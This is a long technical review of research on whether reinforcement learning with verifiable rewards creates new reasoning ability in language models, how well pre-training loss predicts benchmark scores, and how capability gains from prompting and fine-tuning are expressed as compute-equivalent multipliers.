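If RLVR only amplifies solutions that the base model already has, the base model should catch up with the trained model given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing pass@k on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after training. Most of the models in the mathematics tests were Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

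The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

Lucky guesses could explain the base models' success on mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The programming results, where luck matters much less, also suggest that the base models' success isn't just lucky guessing.

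The gains came from an increase in the number of problems that the model solved nearly every time. After training, fewer problems had a success rate of 10% or 20%, but more had a rate of zero. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from a difficult American school competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 solutions per problem in training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap either.

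Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to argue that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own solutions, so they were not unusual outputs for it. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model per problem.

Perplexity is also a weak test of novelty because it averages over all the tokens in a solution, so one decisive but unlikely idea can have little effect on the perplexity of a long solution. A solution that the base model would almost never find can therefore have about the same perplexity as the model's own solutions.

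### Why rare solutions disappear

Exact reweighting raises every nonzero success rate, so pass@k would rise on every problem the base model can sometimes solve. It therefore could not cause the loss of coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the loss to the small number of solutions sampled in real training.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct solution in 92% of cases, and the update then gets no signal from that problem. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared weights and make the model's output less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before training has reinforced it often enough. The base model would have found it within 256 attempts 92% of the time, so losing it noticeably lowers pass@256.

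Zhou tested a remedy based on this diagnosis. Before training on a problem, the method samples eight solutions from the base model. If none is correct, it drops the reward and only keeps the trained model close to the base model's distribution on that problem. In three training runs on a set of olympiad problems, this gave higher pass@1 and better coverage than ordinary GRPO. The method preserves solutions that the base model can already produce but cannot discover new ones.

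In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of the base model and the trained model on each other's solutions as training progressed. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell, so the trained model was increasingly producing solutions that were already probable under the base model. The trained model's perplexity on the base model's solutions rose, even when those solutions were correct. This test is more informative than the one by Yue and colleagues because it covers many problems and shows that training also made some correct solutions less likely.

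Performance improved mostly on problems for which the base model had already given correct solutions a relatively high probability. Training tended to make correct solutions even less probable if they had started out improbable. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling, since training can seldom reinforce a solution that the model seldom produces. They also found that updates on some problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. Pass@128 fell more between two checkpoints when this interference was stronger.

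One model, for example, could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the model gradually stopped using code, although code had been the better method on Minerva.

The table shows some results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. SELF is an alternative that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

| Benchmark | One attempt, base | One attempt, GRPO | Many attempts, base | Many attempts, GRPO | Many attempts, SELF |
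|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9% | 28.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 67.6% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 59.7% | 80.4% | 96.0% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Minerva | 11.6% | 29.4% | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |

GRPO raised the one-attempt score in all 12 pairings of three models with four benchmarks, and lowered the many-attempt score in 10 of them. One of the two exceptions was on AIME 2024.

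SELF trains only on problems that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding, so easy problems can't dominate. It also replaces the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the base model and π the trained one. The usual penalty averages over what the trained model still writes, so it stays small when the model stops producing a solution. The replacement averages over what the base model writes, which makes it equivalent to adding ordinary next-token loss on the base model's solutions. With both changes, the many-attempt score was above the base model's in 9 of the 12 cases, while one-attempt scores stayed close to those of GRPO. RLVR therefore doesn't always shrink coverage, though it often does.

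### Distillation and the network's internal states

A model can also learn to reason by distillation, here meaning supervised fine-tuning on long solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version clearly outperformed the base model at every k. They conclude that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns that the base model lacks, whereas RLVR can only use what the model itself samples.

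Distillation also changed the network's internals more than RLVR did. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) looked for attention units, called heads, that mattered for reasoning after training but not before. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning added many such heads, most of which lasted. GRPO activated only a few at a time and dropped many of them as the reward fluctuated. These findings fit the view that RLVR mainly adjusts mechanisms the model already has.

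However, switching off the new heads to test whether they matter gave mixed results on AIME 2024. It lowered a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Reasoning as State Transition*, 2026) asked how much of the answer is already present in a model after it reads the question and before it writes anything. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to pick the right answer from the network's internal state at that point. They tested seven related 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, including the base model and ones trained by distillation or reinforcement learning.

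On the hardest set of true-or-false logic puzzles, the best later model beat the base model by 2 points in probe accuracy and by 30 points in written solutions. Most gains in probe accuracy were below 5 points. The exception was MATH, where they were 11 to 12 points, compared with about 50 points for written answers. The probe became more accurate as a model wrote. Further tests showed that this depended mainly on the content of the reasoning, not on the extra computation.

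This shows that the improvement comes from what the model writes, which agrees with the earlier evidence on chain of thought. It doesn't show whether the ability is new, because a model that had learned an entirely new method of working through puzzles would also know little more about the answer before it started. The maximum gains also cover several kinds of post-training, and the distilled models did better than the one trained only by reinforcement learning.

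### Problems just beyond reach

Those who argue that reinforcement learning adds new abilities object to benchmarks of school mathematics and common programming tasks. Pre-training data contains so many of these problems that a base model may have little left to learn about them. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the *ProRL* team blames the loss of coverage on too little reinforcement learning and on overspecialised pre-training.

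Researchers can tell whether a skill is new only if they know what was in the pre-training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore created all of it themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted only if every intermediate step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

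On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. This is the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems the result depended on the training range:

- The base model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations. Training on these raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.
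- Training on easier problems left the model with little reason to extend its skills, and training on much harder ones gave too few successes to learn from.

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that each side is right about some problems, because reinforcement learning sharpens what the model already does well and also extends its abilities when the problems lie at the "edge of competence", where success is rare but possible.

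A second experiment tested whether skill at problems set in one context, such as animals in a zoo, would carry over to another, such as teachers in a school. The researchers varied how much of the second context the base model saw in pre-training. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when that context was absent or made up only 0.1% of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, although the pre-training examples in that context were all very simple.

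These models are tiny by current standards, and artificial arithmetic has a much simpler structure than real mathematics. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to real problems and to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 solutions per problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

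GRPO with a small number of teacher solutions raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is striking given how few teacher solutions were used, but reinforcement learning did not achieve it alone. The teacher may have supplied the new patterns, as in distillation, and GRPO may then have made them reliable.

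### Combining known skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked for this in Countdown, a generalisation of the Game of 24 in which players combine numbers to reach a target. They sorted solutions by the structure of the calculation. In (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40, the two brackets can be calculated independently, while in 3 + 5 × (7 − 2) = 28, each operation after the subtraction needs the previous result.

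After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training and could use structures that were new to them. They mastered shallow, balanced structures before deep, uneven ones. Solutions with most of the computation on the right-hand side, as in the second example, remained fragile. A pass@k score would not show these differences.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tests larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters. It joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second, and uses these pairs for reinforcement learning. The test chains three problems together. The table shows the average accuracy over eight attempts.

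| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The skill clearly carried over from chains of two to chains of three. But the result is an average accuracy, so the base models might have solved the same chains given hundreds of attempts. Chaining also mainly tests whether a model can apply several known methods in order, which is a lesser skill than finding a new one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that most work on composition has studied prompting or supervised fine-tuning, and that researchers know much less about the effects of reinforcement learning.

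### Telling elicitation from new ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Both sides of the dispute use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to separate elicitation from new ability, but the result depends on k. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, and training raises this to 5%. With 256 attempts, the base model has only a 23% chance of solving it at least once, while the trained model almost always does. Training then appears to have added a new ability, although the base model would probably have solved the problem within a few thousand attempts.

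Raising k without limit doesn't help show what a base model can already do, because the model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. With enough attempts it would produce almost any solution, as would a program that picks tokens at random. Saying that a solution is "already in the base model" therefore means little without a number of samples that someone could actually draw.

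Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem 60% of the time. Two researchers could agree about everything the models do and still describe this improvement differently. One could call it elicitation because the base model could already do every step, and the other could call it a new ability because no realistic amount of sampling would have replaced the training.

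Loss would not settle the question for them, because raising the success rate from one in ten billion to 60% needs a KL divergence of only about 13 nats per response, or 0.013 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

It would be more useful to compare the number of samples the base model needs to solve each problem with the number drawn during training. If the base model needs fewer, searching its samples would have worked as well. If it would need millions of times more, training built something that search could not practically have found. When solutions are very rare, an evaluator could estimate the base model's success rate step by step instead of waiting for a complete success.

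The comparison also needs problems that a model can't solve by guessing, and prompts that get the best performance from base models. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, so their results may understate what those models can do. Help from a teacher must be absent or measured separately, which excludes the method of Cai and colleagues as it stands. Zhou adds that real expansion should produce correct solutions to problems far beyond the base model's ability, whereas better preservation should help mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves.

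Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran an experiment that meets most of these conditions, and they found gains on problems that the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts. Nobody can easily repeat the experiment with a leading commercial model, because outsiders don't know what its pre-training data contained, and a solution that looks new might have appeared in that data.

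## How well pre-training loss predicts benchmark scores

Among base models with similar training, a lower pre-training loss usually goes with higher benchmark scores, and developers use loss to forecast what a larger model will be able to do. These forecasts are less reliable when the models differ in their training data, and they fail for models that have had further training. Prompts, scaffolds and post-training can all raise a model's scores without lowering its loss.

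### Models with the same loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models used the same tokenizer and nearly the same design, so they differed mainly in size and amount of training text.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. In another, they trained 28 smaller models, each to the end of its own schedule. In both experiments, models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size or length of training. The table shows the correlation between loss and score in the first experiment. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfect straight line as loss fell.

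| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a description | −0.994 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.963 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams in many subjects | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −0.874 |
| GSM8K in Chinese | The same problems, translated | −0.829 |

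On the first three benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start of training. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. On MMLU, for example, where questions have four options, accuracy stayed near 25% until that point.

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if it is absent in small models and appears in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that the sudden appearance comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partial progress. To test this, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exam benchmarks with the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold but never fell below 0.75, the score a model gets by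 giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The early improvement could therefore come from models becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers.

The value of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and this mixture of text. It may also depend on the prompt. The GSM8K prompts included worked examples of reasoning, and a model that had to answer immediately might need a lower loss to start succeeding.

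The average loss over a whole corpus may predict scores this well because all these models trained on the same mixture. The average could fall without any change in the loss on the answers, but these models probably improved on each kind of text in much the same order, so their average loss could stand in for their loss on the answers. If so, the relation should weaken when models train on different mixtures.

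### Models from different developers

Comparing models with different tokenizers requires a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as bits per character. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. The first splits them into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats per token, and the second into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 nats. The second model has a higher perplexity, 11.0 against 7.4, but it predicts the text better because its total loss is lower, 480 nats against 500. Dividing by the number of characters and converting to bits gives 0.69 bits per character for the second model and 0.72 for the first.

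Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, used this measure to compare 31 public models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks. The title refers to compression because a good predictor can compress text by encoding likely tokens in few bits. The researchers collected recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have seen, and gave every model the same context length, 1,900 tokens.

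Average scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose (correlation −0.93). Predictions from the line were typically off by 3.1 percentage points, so they can separate a weak model from a strong one, but not two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

The close fit also depended partly on which models the researchers included. They tested only base models, reasoning that a fine-tuned model no longer predicts arbitrary text, and only well-trained ones, because weak models' scores are noisy. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because a statistical test suggested they had seen benchmark questions in training. These models scored higher than their bits per character implied. Excluding them was reasonable, but their results show that scores can rise for reasons that loss on fresh text does not capture.

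In a later study, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that the relation between loss and programming scores was curved rather than linear. They first repeated the earlier method with several newer code models and saw no clear relation. Some models wrote code in a form that the test program couldn't extract, and others had instruction data mixed into their pre-training, which raised their scores.

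To put the models on an equal footing, the researchers briefly trained each one on about 5,000 examples in the right format. Before this training, the program found no code in 136 of StarCoder2-3B's responses on one benchmark, and afterwards in only one. The researchers then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score, so

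log S = a − bB,

where S is the score, B is bits per character, and a and b are constants. Equal cuts in B then multiply the score by equal factors. If one cut raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next cut of the same size raises it to 45%. The chance of getting every step of a long solution right, exp(−nL), has the same shape. The formula can't hold as scores approach 100%, however.

Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. Their curve fitted the combined score much better than scores on individual tasks. It fitted poorly for SQL, the database query language, and one multilingual benchmark hardly followed it. The study also shows that even a base model's score depends partly on whether it gives its answers in the expected format, which has little to do with how well it predicts code.

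### Forecasts from small models

Developers want to know how a large model will perform before they pay to train it. A common method is to train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and scores, and extend it. One such curve is

y = a exp(cx) + b,

where y is the score, x is the loss and the other letters are constants.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often pre-training loss predicts benchmark scores, using results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. Scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, they got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve or showed no trend.

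This result conflicts less with the findings of Du and colleagues than it might seem. Scores on the four benchmarks with a threshold in their experiment would probably count as sudden jumps here, because nobody could have forecast the later rise from models still scoring at chance. We can therefore use loss to predict that two models will perform alike, even when we can't use it to forecast how well a model with lower loss will perform.

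The choice of test text can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They measured each model's loss on two texts, one from C4 and one of code in 100 programming languages, and compared the losses with scores on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
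|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both kinds of model follow the same curve | C4 models score much higher at a given loss |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | RedPajama models score higher at a given loss | C4 models score higher at a given loss |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. A likely reason for the change is that RedPajama contains code, so models trained on it predict code better than their general ability would suggest. A model trained on C4 would have to be better at most other things to reach the same loss on code.

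Whether a relation appears also depends on the details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in the other study, which gave the models a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible only in the data from Gadre and colleagues, because the other study's models had losses too close together to show it. Some studies may therefore fail to find a relation because they test models with losses that are too similar.

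Lourie and colleagues used results from only two projects, and they expect better methods may make forecasts more reliable. They recommend checking that a task follows a predictable curve before extending that curve.

### Equal predictions, different networks

Two networks can predict text equally well and still differ in what they learn from further training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this with masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. Because the training text was artificial, they could calculate its entropy and confirm that the loss had almost reached its minimum. They measured each network's usefulness mostly by training a simple classifier on its internal states, for instance to recover part of a sentence's grammatical structure.

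Researchers produced models with nearly equal losses in three ways. The simplest was to keep training after the loss had levelled off. Accuracy on the later task still rose, by 1.6% on text from a random grammar and by 4.0% on text from a simpler generator. Another was to vary model size. Among models with the same loss, larger ones were up to 6.9% more accurate on the grammar text and 2.0% more accurate on text written by OPT, a language model from Meta.

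For the third comparison, the researchers trained a network to do badly on later tasks while keeping its loss low. The table compares it with an ordinary network of the same size (235 million parameters) on two classification tasks. The last row shows a hypothetical network whose internal states are the true probabilities of each word.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
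| Training to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities only | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The imaginary network has the lowest possible loss and the worst results. Perfect predictions therefore don't guarantee internal states that a classifier can use.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to "flatness", meaning how little small changes to the weights affect the loss. Many settings of the weights can give the same predictions. Training examples keep shifting the weights even after the average loss stops falling. Liu and colleagues prove, for a basic training method, that these shifts tend to move the weights towards flatter settings. By their measure, the deliberately harmed network was less than half as flat as the ordinary one. A larger network has more possible settings, including flatter ones.

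We can learn little about prompting from these experiments, because if two models gave identical probabilities for every continuation of a prompt, they would write equally good answers, however different their internal states. The differences appear when someone trains a classifier on those states or fine-tunes the network. Real language models are also far from the minimum loss, as Du and colleagues point out, so differences in loss matter more for them than in this experiment.

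### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Longer pre-training normally lowers a base model's loss, but it may make the model harder to improve afterwards. According to *EvoLM*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pre-training beyond a certain point harms later fine-tuning. The model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, and fine-tuning erases more of what it had learned. Choosing the base model with the lowest loss could therefore produce a worse assistant.

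The evidence in *EvoLM* itself is milder. The study trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, through every stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Doubling the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model from 160 to 320 billion tokens raised its average on multiple-choice benchmarks from 52.3% to 52.5%. After the same further training, which concentrated on mathematics, the model with more pre-training was better at mathematics, but its majority-vote accuracy on a mixture of code, logic, table and common-sense questions was 29.9%, against 31.6% for the model with less. These mixed results are a weak case against longer pre-training, but they do show that it brought little benefit.

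Another experiment in the study found larger effects. It compared models trained for a full run of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion tokens. All the models received the same supervised fine-tuning before the comparison. The last two columns of the table give the share of easy MATH problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

| Pre-training | Multiple choice, before fine-tuning | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
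|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Each checkpoint was almost as good as the model from the matching full run before fine-tuning, but solved far fewer problems after it. The checkpoints had not reached the final stage of training, when adjustments to the weights normally become smaller and smaller. The prompted tests by Du and colleagues could not have revealed such a difference because they involved no fine-tuning.

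After post-training, loss may no longer predict scores at all. *EvoLM* found correlations close to zero between post-trained models' perplexity on held-out text and their accuracy on six sets of questions, two on mathematics and one each on code, logic, tables and common sense. The paper attributes this to miscalibration, meaning that post-training changes how confident a model is, which affects perplexity more than accuracy.

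A reward model's scores predicted accuracy much better. For each problem, the researchers sampled 16 solutions and had an 8-billion-parameter reward model score them. They compared the average score with majority-vote accuracy across versions of a single 1-billion-parameter base model given different amounts of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The correlations were mostly between 0.62 and 0.84, but the scores predicted accuracy poorly on the common-sense questions.

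The comparison favours the reward model in some ways. It was eight times larger than the models it evaluated, and its scores were based on their own solutions, whereas perplexity measures how well they predict somebody else's text. The models also shared a base model, so their perplexities may have covered too narrow a range to show a trend. The reward in reinforcement learning came from a program that checked answers, not from this reward model. Training the models to maximise the reward model's scores would probably have made those scores less trustworthy.

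### Loss on answers and reasoning

Loss predicts benchmark scores better when evaluators measure it on text that resembles the task. Huang and colleagues found that MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.890 with bits per character on web pages and −0.930 with bits per character on textbooks. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between general-knowledge scores and loss on code. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

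The most direct approach is to measure loss on the correct answers. Lourie and colleagues describe two-stage forecasts by the developers of Llama 3 and by Bhagia and colleagues. The first stage predicts a larger model's loss on a task from the computation used to train it, and the second converts this loss into accuracy. The loss on an answer can improve long before the model gets any questions right, so even small models' losses are useful for forecasting.

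The second stage is less certain, because accuracy also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% and the probability of the most likely wrong answer from 15% to 30%. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats, but a model that always gives its most probable answer is still wrong.

Measuring loss only on the final answer also understates what a model can do when it reasons first. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the model had a loss of 1.20 nats on the immediate answer but only 0.06 nats in total on the three written steps. An evaluator who wants to predict the model's success rate with reasoning should therefore include the steps when measuring loss.

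Benchmarks rarely supply such steps in a suitable form, so evaluators can take them from a stronger model's solutions. The rBridge method, from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), uses reasoning traces in this way to forecast how well larger models will reason. Better training may lower a small model's loss on the correct steps even if the model still fails every problem in the benchmark.

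A trace is only one of many good solutions, however, so a model that solves the problem another way will have a high loss on it. The demonstrations for InstructGPT have the same weakness. Giving more weight to the tokens that matter can help, as LongPPL did for long documents. But choosing those tokens is harder for reasoning, because a step that is essential to one solution may not appear in another.

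### When a comparison of losses is sound

Losses are directly comparable only between models with the same tokenizer. Otherwise the evaluator should divide each model's total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text. Either unit works if everyone uses it, but the two give different figures because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

The models must also predict the same test text with the same amount of context. The losses that developers report from their own training runs don't meet this condition, because each run uses different data. The text should be new to all the models, or one of them may score well because it saw the text in training. The text should also resemble the intended task and be long enough. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the correlation with general knowledge scores stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

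Finally, the models should be at the same stage of training. Loss would usually favour a base model over a chat model, even on tasks where users would find the base model useless. The post-trained models in *EvoLM* were all at similar stages, yet their perplexities didn't predict their scores. Loss is most dependable for comparing base models that have completed similar training runs on similar data. Even then, a developer who plans to sample many answers per problem may do better to compare the models' coverage.

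## Measuring the gains in training compute, and what follows for compute thresholds

Loss doesn't reflect most of these gains, so researchers need another scale to compare improvements from prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues convert each gain into the extra pre-training compute that would have produced it. Percentage points would be a poor scale because ten points may be much harder to gain on a mathematics benchmark than on a knowledge test. Some governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate, so the same conversion shows how much capability such a rule can miss.

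### The compute-equivalent gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute F, without the enhancement. The developer should have spent F efficiently, so that no smaller amount could reach p.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute F, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute F′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
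4. Divide F′ by F. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

In tests by Wei and colleagues, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved more GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter model did without it. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, and pre-training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model used about 9 times as much compute (540/62). The compute gain from chain-of-thought prompting is therefore at least about 9 within this family of models.

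If we use loss as the score instead, the gain is exactly 1. The prompt leaves the smaller model's loss unchanged, so matching it takes no extra compute and p* equals p. A chat model that predicts ordinary text worse than its base model does has a gain below 1 by this measure, even if users much prefer it.

Davidson and colleagues think the figure of 9 is too high, because the largest PaLM had too little training text for its size. It was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 12.6 for the 62-billion-parameter version. If Google had used the same compute to train a smaller model on more text, the score without chain of thought would have been higher, and less compute would have been needed to match the score with it.

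They also made a second estimate, from tests that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023 on models they expected to be better trained. On seven benchmarks, chain of thought improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by between 1.2 and 2. Few of these benchmarks involve mathematics, which probably explains part of the difference from the first estimate. On an eighth, the mathematics test Aqua, the estimated gain was 0.05. This figure is meaningless, because without chain of thought the model with 175 billion parameters did worse than the one with 52 billion, so the fitted curve sloped downwards. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score on Aqua by more than ten points.

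Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results to examine 14 enhancements, some of which are shown in the table. The third column gives the extra training as a share of pre-training compute, and the last gives the computation per answer as a multiple of the original.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
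| Retrieval added to a trained model | over 43 on one set of Wikipedia text; almost none on two other tests | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 |
| LATS | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
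| Minerva's scientific fine-tuning | about 5 on science; over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

The Wikipedia figure for retrieval is the only one in the table that comes from perplexity.

The figure for InstructGPT is the product of two estimates, 30 for supervised fine-tuning and 130 for reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic because it is based on how often people preferred the model's responses, which the training aimed to improve.

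Some gains are large because extra pre-training would have helped very little. If no amount of pre-training would let a bare model do the task, the gain is meaningless. A language model that can't run code or browse the web will fail a task that requires either, so Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agent scaffolds.

Estimates that extend a curve beyond the data can be especially fragile. For LATS on HotPotQA, the researchers estimated the effect of scale from only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They assumed GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, and it scored 15 points higher. LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, so they estimated that its gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90. The researchers describe their estimate as very uncertain.

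A gain measured at one model size may not hold at another, since chain of thought helps large models more than small ones. We also can't simply multiply the gains from several enhancements. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when enhancements help with the same task, but they found too few studies that reported both separate and combined results to test this.

### How much reasoning models gained

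Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applied the same measure to the first reasoning models. Its 2025 article *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, probably its predecessor. The reasoning models in the study probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their ordinary counterparts.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating score to pre-training compute for one developer's ordinary models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute used for the ordinary model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 9 times the pre-training compute.

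In its simplest form, the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + v log F))),

where s is the score as a fraction, F is the compute, and u and v are constants. It is easier to understand through the odds, s/(1 − s), because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 3. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1 to 3, so it corresponds to a gain of 10.

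The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope. The same rise would correspond to a gain of only 3.2 if ten times the compute multiplied the odds by 9, but about 100 if it multiplied them by 1.7. With only a few models to fit, researchers can't measure the slope precisely. The curve also flattens near the top. With the original factor of 3, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 1.09, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 4.4, although a one-point difference might come from a few badly written questions.

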